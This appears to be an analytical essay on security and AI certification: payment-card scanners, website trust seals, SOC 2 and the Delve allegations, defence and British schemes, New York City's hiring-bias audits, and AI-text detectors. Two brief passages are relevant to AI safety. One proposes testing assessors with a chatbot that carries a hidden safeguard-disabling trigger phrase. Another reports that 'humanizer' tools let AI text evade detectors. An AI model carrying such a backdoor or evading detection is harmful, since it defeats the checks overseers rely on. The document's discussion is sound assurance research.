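Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006, and they own and govern it in equal shares. The council maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers areas including network security, access to data and staff policies. A shop that takes cards has to show its bank that it complies, or it may lose its account. The card companies control the rule that created the market for security assessors, and they have a reason to want it to work, since fraud makes people less willing to use cards.

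The council also approves the assessors. Scanning vendors probe a merchant's website from the internet, and qualified security assessors visit the merchant and inspect its systems. Every merchant has to fill in a questionnaire and pass a scan each quarter, but only the largest always need a visit. In April 2019 the council listed 97 approved scanning vendors. To join the list, a vendor must pay a fee and find flaws in a test system. Merchants then choose a vendor from the list and pay it.

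Some certified companies still lost their customers' data. The retailer Target had been certified as compliant before thieves took the details of 40 million cards in 2013. One breach proves little about certification, because no standard stops every attack. To test how strict the certification scans were, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass.

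The researchers hired six scanning services, four approved by the council and two not. Each service first scanned the shop with all its flaws. The researchers then fixed only what the service told them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Scanner | Approved by the council? | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
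|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system, though one cost six times as much as the other.

Some of the failures were technical. No scanner found the flaw that let an attacker type database commands into a login page, although their traffic showed that they had tested for it. One scanner sent the shop 147,038 requests. Flaws of this kind are hard to find from outside, and four general website scanners did little better.

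Other failures are harder to excuse. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. The others recorded the problem as minor and passed the shop. Five of the six broke the guidelines in this way or a similar one. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict scanner may lose customers who get tired of failing. The experiment can't show whether this explains the leniency, because it did not vary who paid the scanners.

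They then ran 17 gentler tests on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, while 43 per cent had two or more. They assumed that the sites had passed a scan, since banks require one, but could not confirm it. The 86 per cent figure also depends heavily on one test, which found that 63 per cent of sites had a page that loaded a script from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered it. This is a real weakness, but it takes some effort to exploit. Only 5 per cent of sites had a database open to the internet.

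The same data contain some evidence that scanning works. Every scanner in the experiment required the test shop to fix three flaws: a database without a password, browsable file directories, and an outdated web command. None of the real sites had either of the first two, and 4 per cent had the third. Only one scanner required the script check that most real sites lacked, and none detected that the shop accepted passwords over an unencrypted connection, a flaw found in 14 per cent of real sites. Merchants may well fix what scanners require and leave the rest. But modern web software prevents some of these flaws by default, so scanning may not be the only reason they were rare.

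Even a perfect scanner would cover only a small part of the standard. The longest questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner can check the answers to 31. Small merchants, who are the great majority, answer the rest themselves.

The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it often warned or removed scanning vendors after customers complained, and that it kept changing its test system so that vendors could not learn the answers. But a merchant that passes too easily has little reason to complain. The council also passed the study to the companies that run its tests. In March 2016 the FTC (2016), America's consumer protection regulator, ordered nine companies that do on-site audits to explain how they worked with clients and what else they sold them. It also asked what percentage of clients passed, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

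### Website trust seals

Card companies lose money when security fails, so they have some reason to police their assessors. Nobody had a comparable reason to police the privacy seals that websites displayed in the late 1990s as a sign that an outside body had approved their handling of personal data. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, whose founding companies preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed seals as an alternative to general privacy rules.

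Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites to test whether those with a seal deserved more trust. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites automatically. It gave each web form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

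| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among certified sites | Untrustworthy among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A TRUSTe seal was therefore a small warning sign. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely to have one. In Edelman's data, about 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, against 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. The result held when he allowed for sites' popularity and when he compared only complex sites, which have more ways to fail the checks.

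Economists call this adverse selection. A famous shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a site whose owners plan to sell visitors' addresses gains a lot. If the certifier asks hard questions, the bad site will fail or find the process too expensive. TRUSTe relied mostly on site owners' own statements, so a bad site could get a seal about as easily as a good one, and its owners had more to gain. TRUSTe also earned a fee for each site it approved. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and of 3,416 complaints received since January 2003, it found none that required a site to change anything.

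Edelman suggests that sites can keep paying for a worthless seal because visitors are slow to learn to ignore it, so the good reputation of early members benefits the worse ones that join later. None of the 61 sites with a TRUSTe seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

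TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. That is compatible with Edelman's finding, because the required changes might have had nothing to do with spam or spyware. TRUSTe could fairly object that SiteAdvisor measured things the TRUSTe seal did not promise. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

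TRUSTe's conduct later supported his criticism. The FTC (2015) settled its complaint that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and said it had carried out most of its reviews.

The BBBOnLine seal came from the Better Business Bureau, whose local branches examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe did. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, which looks much better than TRUSTe's record, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The stricter seal also lost in the market. Approval was slow, applications were backlogged, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped accepting new applicants. This weakens the case for Fathom's prediction that competition between verifiers will produce a race to the top.

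### How accountants came to certify security

Business customers should be harder to mislead than people browsing the web, because they have staff who read reports. In the United States, the report they usually request from a software supplier is a SOC 2, which only an accounting firm can issue. The accountants' role dates from a 1992 AICPA standard with a narrower purpose, which was to help a company's financial auditor judge whether an outside payroll firm, for example, had reliable controls. Technology companies began showing these reports to customers as proof of security, a use the standard was not designed for, and around 2010 the AICPA introduced SOC 2 to meet that demand. Accountants thus gained a protected position in a security market without any legislature deciding that they were the best people for the work.

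A SOC 2 report describes a company's systems, lists its security controls and gives the auditor's opinion of them. For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months. Because the company proposes the list of controls, two companies with clean reports can have very different levels of security, and a customer has to read the whole of each report to see the difference.

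Many customers just want to know that a report exists. From the late 2010s, companies such as Vanta and Drata sold software that helped clients get one faster. The software connects to a client's computer systems, collects evidence, supplies standard policies and passes everything to an auditor. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Vanta's annual recurring revenue at about $220 million in 2025, and Drata's at $98 million that January. Automation can improve security if it checks every day what an auditor used to check once a year. But the companies that sell it often recommend the auditor, and their clients want a clean report quickly.

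### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to do this in days with AI. It raised $32 million in July 2025, and Inc. gives its valuation as $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for one of its clients accused it of fraud. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company gave clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which the auditors signed without checking. Delve had quoted the author's company $15,000 for a SOC 2 report but accepted $6,000 for the report, a second certificate and a security test, so the auditor's share would not have paid for much auditing.

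The main evidence is a leaked set of draft reports, 494 of them for SOC 2. One passage describing the client's security appears in 493. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems. All 259 Type II reports stated that four controls could not be tested because the events that would test them had not occurred. According to the reports, no client had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer in the whole period. Even if each company had an independent 95 per cent chance of losing no customer, the chance of all 259 keeping every customer would be less than one in 500,000. One conclusion had the same missing word in every report.

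Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that Delve issued reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and wrote the final versions, and that similar wording was normal because clients use standard sets of controls. It also said that the board minutes were templates for clients to edit. Standard sets of controls explain why reports would list the same controls, but hardly why the tests of those controls would always have the same results. Delve also said that the auditors supplied the report templates. If so, the auditors might bear more of the blame, but the reports would be no more reliable.

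The drafts are weaker evidence about the final reports, because auditors could have made corrections first. DeepDelver says several published reports match their drafts, and shows one that differs only by a digital signature. The author also had a bad experience as a client, and the leak's origin is disputed.

Delve conceded more in its second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik, its chief executive, apologised to customers and said the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing some audit firms, offering every active client a free new audit, and stopping any automation that touched auditors' work. He still called the accusations a mix of fabrication and selective evidence, and blamed a cyberattacker who had posed as a customer. Infinity Compliance dates the statement to 4 April and reports that Delve has parted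 ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it. Several well-known clients said they were moving to Delve's competitors.

The accusations have not been proved, and *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described them as allegations on 21 May. Some criticism of SOC 2 does not depend on them. Oliver had not verified the allegations, but argued in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the industry had already turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise". If hundreds of companies did use nearly identical reports, their customers accepted those reports and either did not notice the similarity or did not care. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on a flawed certificate. That could eventually make buyers more careful, although they may learn that a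 certificate was flawed only after a breach.

### American defence contractors

The Pentagon is a more powerful customer than any software buyer, but at first it trusted its suppliers to judge their own compliance. From the end of 2017, contractors that handled certain sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting them. The Pentagon then designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose first version, published in January 2020, would have required every contractor to hire an outside assessor.

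The Pentagon relied on a new non-profit, the CMMC Accreditation Body, to approve the assessors. Industry volunteers ran it without government funding, so it had to raise money from the market it was creating. In September 2020 its website offered sponsorships costing up to $500,000. Companies that hoped to become assessors could have paid the body that would decide whether to approve them. After an outcry the body withdrew the offer, and its chairman and another director left the board. There is no evidence that anyone bought an approval. The Pentagon could have avoided this conflict of interest by funding the body.

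The Pentagon scaled back its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors in 2021. Contractors with the least sensitive information can again assess themselves, most of those in a middle group need an outside assessor, and government staff check the few with the most sensitive work. The 2024 rule that put this into law requires the accreditation body to follow an international standard on impartiality. It also bars assessors from examining a company they helped prepare within the previous three years. The contractor still chooses and pays the assessor. But an executive must confirm every year that the company complies, and a false statement can lead to heavy penalties for defrauding the government.

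By the rule's estimates, about 76,600 companies would need outside certification at the middle level, and each small company would spend a little over $100,000 every three years, including its own staff time. Contracts began requiring self-assessment in November 2025, and routine outside certification was due to start on 10 November 2026. It is therefore too early to know whether the scheme makes contractors more secure.

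It may remain hard to tell whether certification has reduced thefts of sensitive information. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the Pentagon for having no measure of results such as reduced risk to that information. In January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising assessors, so it could not be sure that they all met the requirements. The conflict-of-interest rules for assessors have clearly improved since 2020, but that is not yet evidence that thefts have fallen.

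### Cyber Essentials and the safer firms

The most encouraging figures come from Britain's Cyber Essentials, a government scheme launched in 2014. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can access what, and defences against malicious software. A company can answer a questionnaire that an assessor checks, or pay more for Cyber Essentials Plus, in which the assessor tests its computers. The government has required a certificate for some of its contracts since October 2014.

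According to the British government, organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. This is a better measure than the number of certificates or flaws found, because an insurance claim normally means something has gone wrong. But companies that choose to certify may already be more careful, which could produce a large difference in claims even if certification had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5 per cent of careful firms and 5 per cent of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If 90 per cent of certified firms are careful and 90 per cent of uncertified firms are careless, the claim rates will be 0.95 per cent and 4.55 per cent, so certified firms will make 79 per cent fewer claims.

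Sorting that strong is unlikely, so part of the 92 per cent is probably a real effect. A Lancaster University study supports this. Researchers compared 200 known vulnerabilities with the networks of small businesses and concluded that the five controls would block or reduce nearly all of them. Because the study tested the controls themselves, its result doesn't depend on whether careful firms are more likely to be certified, but it applies to certified companies only if they have really put the controls in place.

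When a company requires all its partners to hold the certificate, careless firms must certify along with careful ones, which removes much of the selection bias. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required Cyber Essentials Plus from its roughly 2,800 partner firms and reported about 80 per cent fewer security incidents. However, there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved security in other ways at the same time. A trial that required certificates from randomly chosen suppliers first, and from the rest a year later, would give much better evidence of the certificate's effect.

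Differences in which companies choose to certify can thus make a certificate look better or worse than it is. Careless websites sought TRUSTe's seal because it took little work to get. Cyber Essentials Plus takes more work for a company with old software and shared passwords than for one that is nearly ready, so it should attract the safer firms. When every company has to certify, customers can learn little from which ones have done so, and the certificate is useful only if it makes companies fix security problems or keeps out those that won't.

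### What carries over to AI

The payment card study was possible because security experts largely agree on what a flaw is. They publish lists of known vulnerabilities and score their severity from 0 to 10, and the council's rules require fixing anything that scores 4 or more. Rahaman and colleagues could therefore put a known flaw in a shop and count who missed it. Cyber Essentials likewise works from a short list of common weaknesses with well-understood remedies.

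Some AI assurance could work the same way. A government could give assessors a hiring tool altered to mark down one group of applicants, or a chatbot with a hidden phrase that switches off its safeguards, and see which assessors noticed. It would need to change the tests often, as the card council does, and order some of them through what looks like an ordinary client. It should also check whether assessors who find a flaw then insist on a fix, since most of the card scanners failed at that step.

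Many other AI harms have no agreed test. Experts can dispute whether a companion chatbot is manipulative, whether a difference in hiring rates is unfair, or how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Nobody can plant a flaw in a test system until there is agreement on what counts as a flaw. Developers can also usually patch a vulnerable program, whereas retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce another. The quarterly tests in the AICPA and AIUC offering should catch some of these new faults, but only in behaviour that the tests cover.

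For these harms, an AI certificate is likely to rely more on policies and records. In security certification, these are the hardest parts for outsiders to check and the easiest for software to produce from a template. A law could at first require certificates only for faults that assessors have shown they can find, and pay for research on the rest. Companies would still have a reason to concentrate on the faults the law covered, as online shops seem to have done.

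## New York City's hiring audits from lobbying to results

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best AI case for following an audit requirement from lobbying to results. The law makes employers test hiring software for differences in how often it selects people of different sexes and races, a fault that auditors know how to calculate. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

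### From a duty on sellers to a duty on employers

The first bill, introduced in early 2020, would have regulated the sale of hiring software. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), developers would have needed a bias audit from the past year to sell a tool in the city, and would have had to give buyers a new audit every year at no extra cost. The audit would have covered every group that the city's discrimination law protects, including older and disabled people.

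The enacted text, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021), moved the duty to employers and employment agencies. They may screen candidates with a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

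| | First bill, 2020 | Law, 2021 | City's final rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have the audit | The seller | The employer or agency | The employer or agency |
| Groups the audit must count | All groups that city law protects | Sex, race and ethnicity | Sex, race and ethnicity |
| Decisions covered | Hiring and other terms of employment | Hiring and promotion | Hiring and promotion |
| Software covered | Tools that automatically filter candidates to find preferred ones | Tools whose output helps "substantially" with a decision or replaces human judgment | Tools whose output is the only factor, counts most, or overrules other factors |

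The definition of a covered tool narrowed at some steps, but the Council's final version also broadened it. That version covered software that employers had built themselves or already owned, which the first bill would have missed. It also covered tools that only score people, without picking out preferred candidates.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, later narrowed it significantly by defining what it means to assist a decision "substantially". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's judgment or other factors that pointed to a different conclusion.

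Suppose an employer ranks applicants by giving 40 per cent of the weight to a software score, 40 per cent to a recruiter's rating and 20 per cent to a written test. The employer needs no audit, because the software score counts for no more than the recruiter's rating. It would need one if it shifted one percentage point from the rating to the software score. An employer can therefore avoid the audit requirement with a small change to its scoring, and a rejected candidate has no way to find out what weights it used.

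### What the software and audit firms wanted

The best-documented lobbying came from pymetrics, a New York start-up that assessed candidates with online games. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that pymetrics, which did not sell audits itself, had already hired a team from Northeastern University to check its tests for bias. Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, co-wrote the resulting paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). O'Brien (2021) points out in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools* that the law favoured firms like pymetrics that already published such audits, while their competitors would have to catch up.

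Polli argued that hiring software could do a lot of harm without more transparency. In Wired's *New York City Proposes Regulating Algorithms Used in Hiring* (2021), she agreed that the audit requirement could be tougher but said it was unclear how to make it tougher in practice. She called the bill "moderate, but in a powerful way". HireVue, which sells video interviews, also welcomed a law that would hold its competitors to standards HireVue said it supported. It had already hired the audit firm ORCAA to examine some of its software.

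Other software companies did not want a law. *New York City Proposes Bill to Regulate Algorithms Used in Hiring* (Scofield, 2021) quotes Wired's report that Robert Holden, chair of the Council's technology committee, was hearing from more company representatives than usual. Some assured him that the industry could regulate itself.

Audit firms' published views mostly concern how to do the audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), co-written by staff of the audit firm BABL AI, models its criteria for these audits on financial auditing and treats purely technical measures as insufficient. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe problems with the data, the groups covered and the required measure. They work for Eticas and had built software to help employers comply with New York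 City's rules. Eticas also supported California's SB 813. More demanding audits would protect candidates better and bring such firms more work. But both papers appeared after the rules were final, so they are not evidence that auditors shaped the rules.

### What civil-rights groups asked for

In November 2020, twelve groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, told the sponsor they could not support the bill as drafted. Their letter, S.T.O.P.'s *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), asked for a wider definition of hiring tools, independent auditors, liability for selling or using a biased tool, and a right for applicants to sue. The groups also wanted the city to publish a list of banned tools.

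The New York Civil Liberties Union, which signed the letter, testified separately against the bill. In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz (2020) warned that developers had a financial incentive to audit their own tools or "contract with friendly third parties". Some groups later gave up on audits altogether, and S.T.O.P.'s *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020* asked for a moratorium on the software instead.

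The critics got some of what they wanted. The law requires an independent auditor, covers software built in-house, and preserves candidates' right to sue under other laws. But it created no new right to sue and no penalty for using a tool that an audit finds biased. Disabled people lost protection between the first bill and the law, even though 20 groups had asked the Council to strengthen it in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021). The center's president, Alexandra Givens, complained to O'Brien that late changes had left a bill that required little more than existing civil rights law did.

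Moving the duty from sellers to employers suited people on both sides. The twelve groups had argued that an audit before sale could not measure a tool's effect on a particular employer's applicants. Developers no longer had to provide free annual audits. The change is therefore weak evidence of who had more influence.

### The impact ratio

The law requires auditors to look for disparate impact, meaning that a tool selects one group less often than another, whatever its designer intended. The city's rules measure this with the impact ratio:

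impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for jobs, and the software passes 200 of the men and 120 of the women to a recruiter.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 120 | 15% | 0.75 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups. Federal guidelines suggest 0.8 as a rough threshold for disparate impact, so a ratio of 0.75 would be a warning sign. According to S.T.O.P.'s letter, federal agencies also use tests of statistical significance, and courts have refused to adopt a single measure of discrimination.

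Local Law 144 sets no passing score. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that, under DCWP's guidance, employers need not act on the result. The employer in the example could publish its score of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected woman might use the figure in a lawsuit. NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Public Engagement Showreel* reports that some experts at the Council's 2020 hearing wanted audits to determine whether an employer could legally use a tool.

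For software that scores people instead of selecting them, the rules base the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone tested. This can hide large differences among the top candidates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, it interviews 8 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women. The ratio for interviews is 0.25, but an audit of the scores would not show this.

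### Bad tools that would pass

A tool can also treat every group equally and be useless. If software picked a fifth of applicants at random, each large group would have a selection rate of about 20 per cent and an impact ratio close to 1, but the software would reject about 80 of every 100 applicants who would have done the job well. Stoyanovich (2020), a computer scientist at New York University, asked in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* for audits to check whether a tool finds good candidates better than "a random coin flip". She supported the bill, partly because people would be told that software was judging them. The law did not require the check of effectiveness.

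A good ratio also does not rule out harm to groups the audit does not cover. Suppose a video interview tool marks candidates down for unusual speech or facial movements. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 have a disability that affects either. The tool selects 198 of the other 900 applicants, or 22 per cent, but only two of the 100 disabled applicants. If men and women are selected at the same rate, the impact ratio for sex is 1.0. The ratio for disabled people would be 0.09, but the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

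A practical reason to leave disability out was that data on it is hard to collect. Crowell & Moring noted when the first bill appeared that most employers have no duty to collect demographic data from applicants, and Stoyanovich told the Council that disabled people often do not disclose their disability. The law instead uses the categories that employers report to the federal government. An auditor could still have tested the tool on disabled volunteers, but that would have cost more than using existing records.

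Auditors also have a lot of discretion over the calculation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let them decide how to gain access to the software and how to interpret the evidence. They may exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose it. An auditor might therefore leave out a year with a bad ratio, and a candidate who read the summary would probably not understand why the omission mattered.

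### Few audits in public

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Because employers make that decision themselves and need not publish it, an outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

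Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. These ratios are poor evidence about hiring software in general. The tools may have been fair, but the figures would look the same if employers with worse results had kept them private. An employer that dislikes its audit result has a strong reason to give the software slightly less weight in its decisions and conclude that the law no longer applies.

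Interviews with people who did the audits help explain the low numbers. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and developers, and disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law left so much undefined that auditors and their clients had to work out for themselves what it required. *Auditing Work* also found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool.

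### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling DCWP's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

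DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so they were among the employers most visibly trying to comply. The finding suggests that many published audits were defective, but it does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

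DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had made it rely on complaints. The first point is weak because an agency that relies on complaints will miss violations nobody reports, and candidates are unlikely to complain about software if nobody has told them it exists. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to follow up fully on the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper and Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describe the main findings in much the same way.

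An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost about $546,000. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20,000, an employer that cared only about fines would buy one as soon as it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above 4 per cent. Few employers can have thought the chance was that high in the law's first two years.

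### Changes in 2026

Enforcement may now become stricter. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and Hoodline (2026) reported in May that seven council members were sponsoring a bill to create an AI watchdog.

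More inspectors would help with employers that ignore the law or publish poor audits, but would help less with those that have kept their software just outside the three-part test, unless DCWP also rewrote the test.

Connecticut modeled its law on New York's but left out the audit requirement. From October 2027, its employers must tell candidates what a hiring tool does and what data it uses. Audit firms will still be able to sell bias testing there, because courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they decide discrimination claims.

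### Software firms or employers?

One explanation for the weak results is that hiring-software firms obtained a law they could easily meet. Pymetrics lobbied for the law, already had the kind of audit it required, and did not press for stricter requirements. Stoyanovich told O'Brien that the requirements were "very easy to meet". The firms' influence helps explain why New York has an audit law and why the audit measures so little.

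The influence of Pymetrics and audit firms does not explain the shortage of audits. Pymetrics would have gained more from a definition that forced its competitors' customers to buy audits too, and audit firms lost sales every time an employer decided that its software was not covered. If either group had controlled the final rules, the three-part test for covered software would probably have been much broader.

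Employers benefited most from that test because they decide how much weight to give the software, and therefore whether the law applies to them. There is better evidence that they used this freedom than that they lobbied for it. In 2021, the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce said the law was unlikely to burden employers. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues attribute the lobbying to "industry", which can include software companies as well as employers, and some software companies had wanted no law at all.

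The evidence therefore suggests that employers' discretion is the main reason for the lack of audits, and that poor enforcement made it worse. The misdirected phone calls were the city's own failure, not a result of lobbying. If DCWP now inspects employers seriously and many more audits appear, that will show that enforcement was a bigger problem than the definition. If employers instead show inspectors that a recruiter's opinion counts for as much as the software, the city will have to change the rules to get more audits.

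## Whether detectors and model tests measure the harm

New York's impact ratio is easy to calculate but misses much of what can go wrong in hiring. Detectors and tests of AI models may also fail to measure the harm that matters. Their results are less certain too, because a detector only estimates whether a photograph is fake, while an employer can count how many women its software selected.

### Rare fakes and false alarms

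A detector can err by flagging a real item as fake (a false positive) or by missing a fake (a false negative). Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more fakes through, so a vendor can improve either error rate by worsening the other.

Buyers also need to know how often an alarm is right, which depends on the base rate, meaning the share of items that are fake. Suppose a tool catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real items, and 1 item in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are fake and the tool catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 real items. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are right. The general formula is

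share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate, d is the share of fakes the tool catches, and f is the share of real items it wrongly flags. The table applies it to 100,000 items, with d at 95 per cent throughout.

| Items that are fake | Real items wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
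| 1 in 100 | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 950 | 495 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

A test with equal numbers of real and fake items can therefore make a tool look far more reliable than it will be in use. The same problem can arise in rules. Kansas wanted gun-detection software with no more than 5 per cent false positives. That could mean 5 per cent of alarms, which would be a demanding standard, or 5 per cent of the harmless objects on camera. In the second case nearly every alarm would be false, because far fewer than 1 in 100 objects in schools are guns. A person who checks each alarm, as ZeroEyes's staff do, can remove most of the false ones, but this costs money and does not help with guns the software misses.

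### Text detectors

The best commercial detectors are now good at telling entirely human writing from entirely AI writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on versions of them written by each of four AI models. Pangram, the most accurate detector, wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2 per cent of the AI ones. GPTZero did slightly worse, especially on short reviews, while an older free detector wrongly flagged 31 to 78 per cent of human passages, depending on the genre. The researchers chose each detector's threshold to suit these same passages, which makes all the detectors look more accurate than they are, but Pangram also did well at other thresholds.

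The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text from newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a short prompt. They missed between 10 and 18 per cent when the AI had first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style. Pangram missed almost half of the scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote this way.

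Epoch AI found no errors in 495 passages, but by the usual statistical standard the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 300. The passages were also by well-known writers, and students may write differently.

Many students write a draft and ask an AI to improve it, so their work is neither fully human nor fully AI-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) imitated this by having Gemini polish 642 abstracts of published papers. They also had Gemini write new abstracts from the papers, then ran all the versions through a "humanizer", a program that alters AI text to evade detectors.

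| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25, polished by AI | 80% | 49% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25, after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

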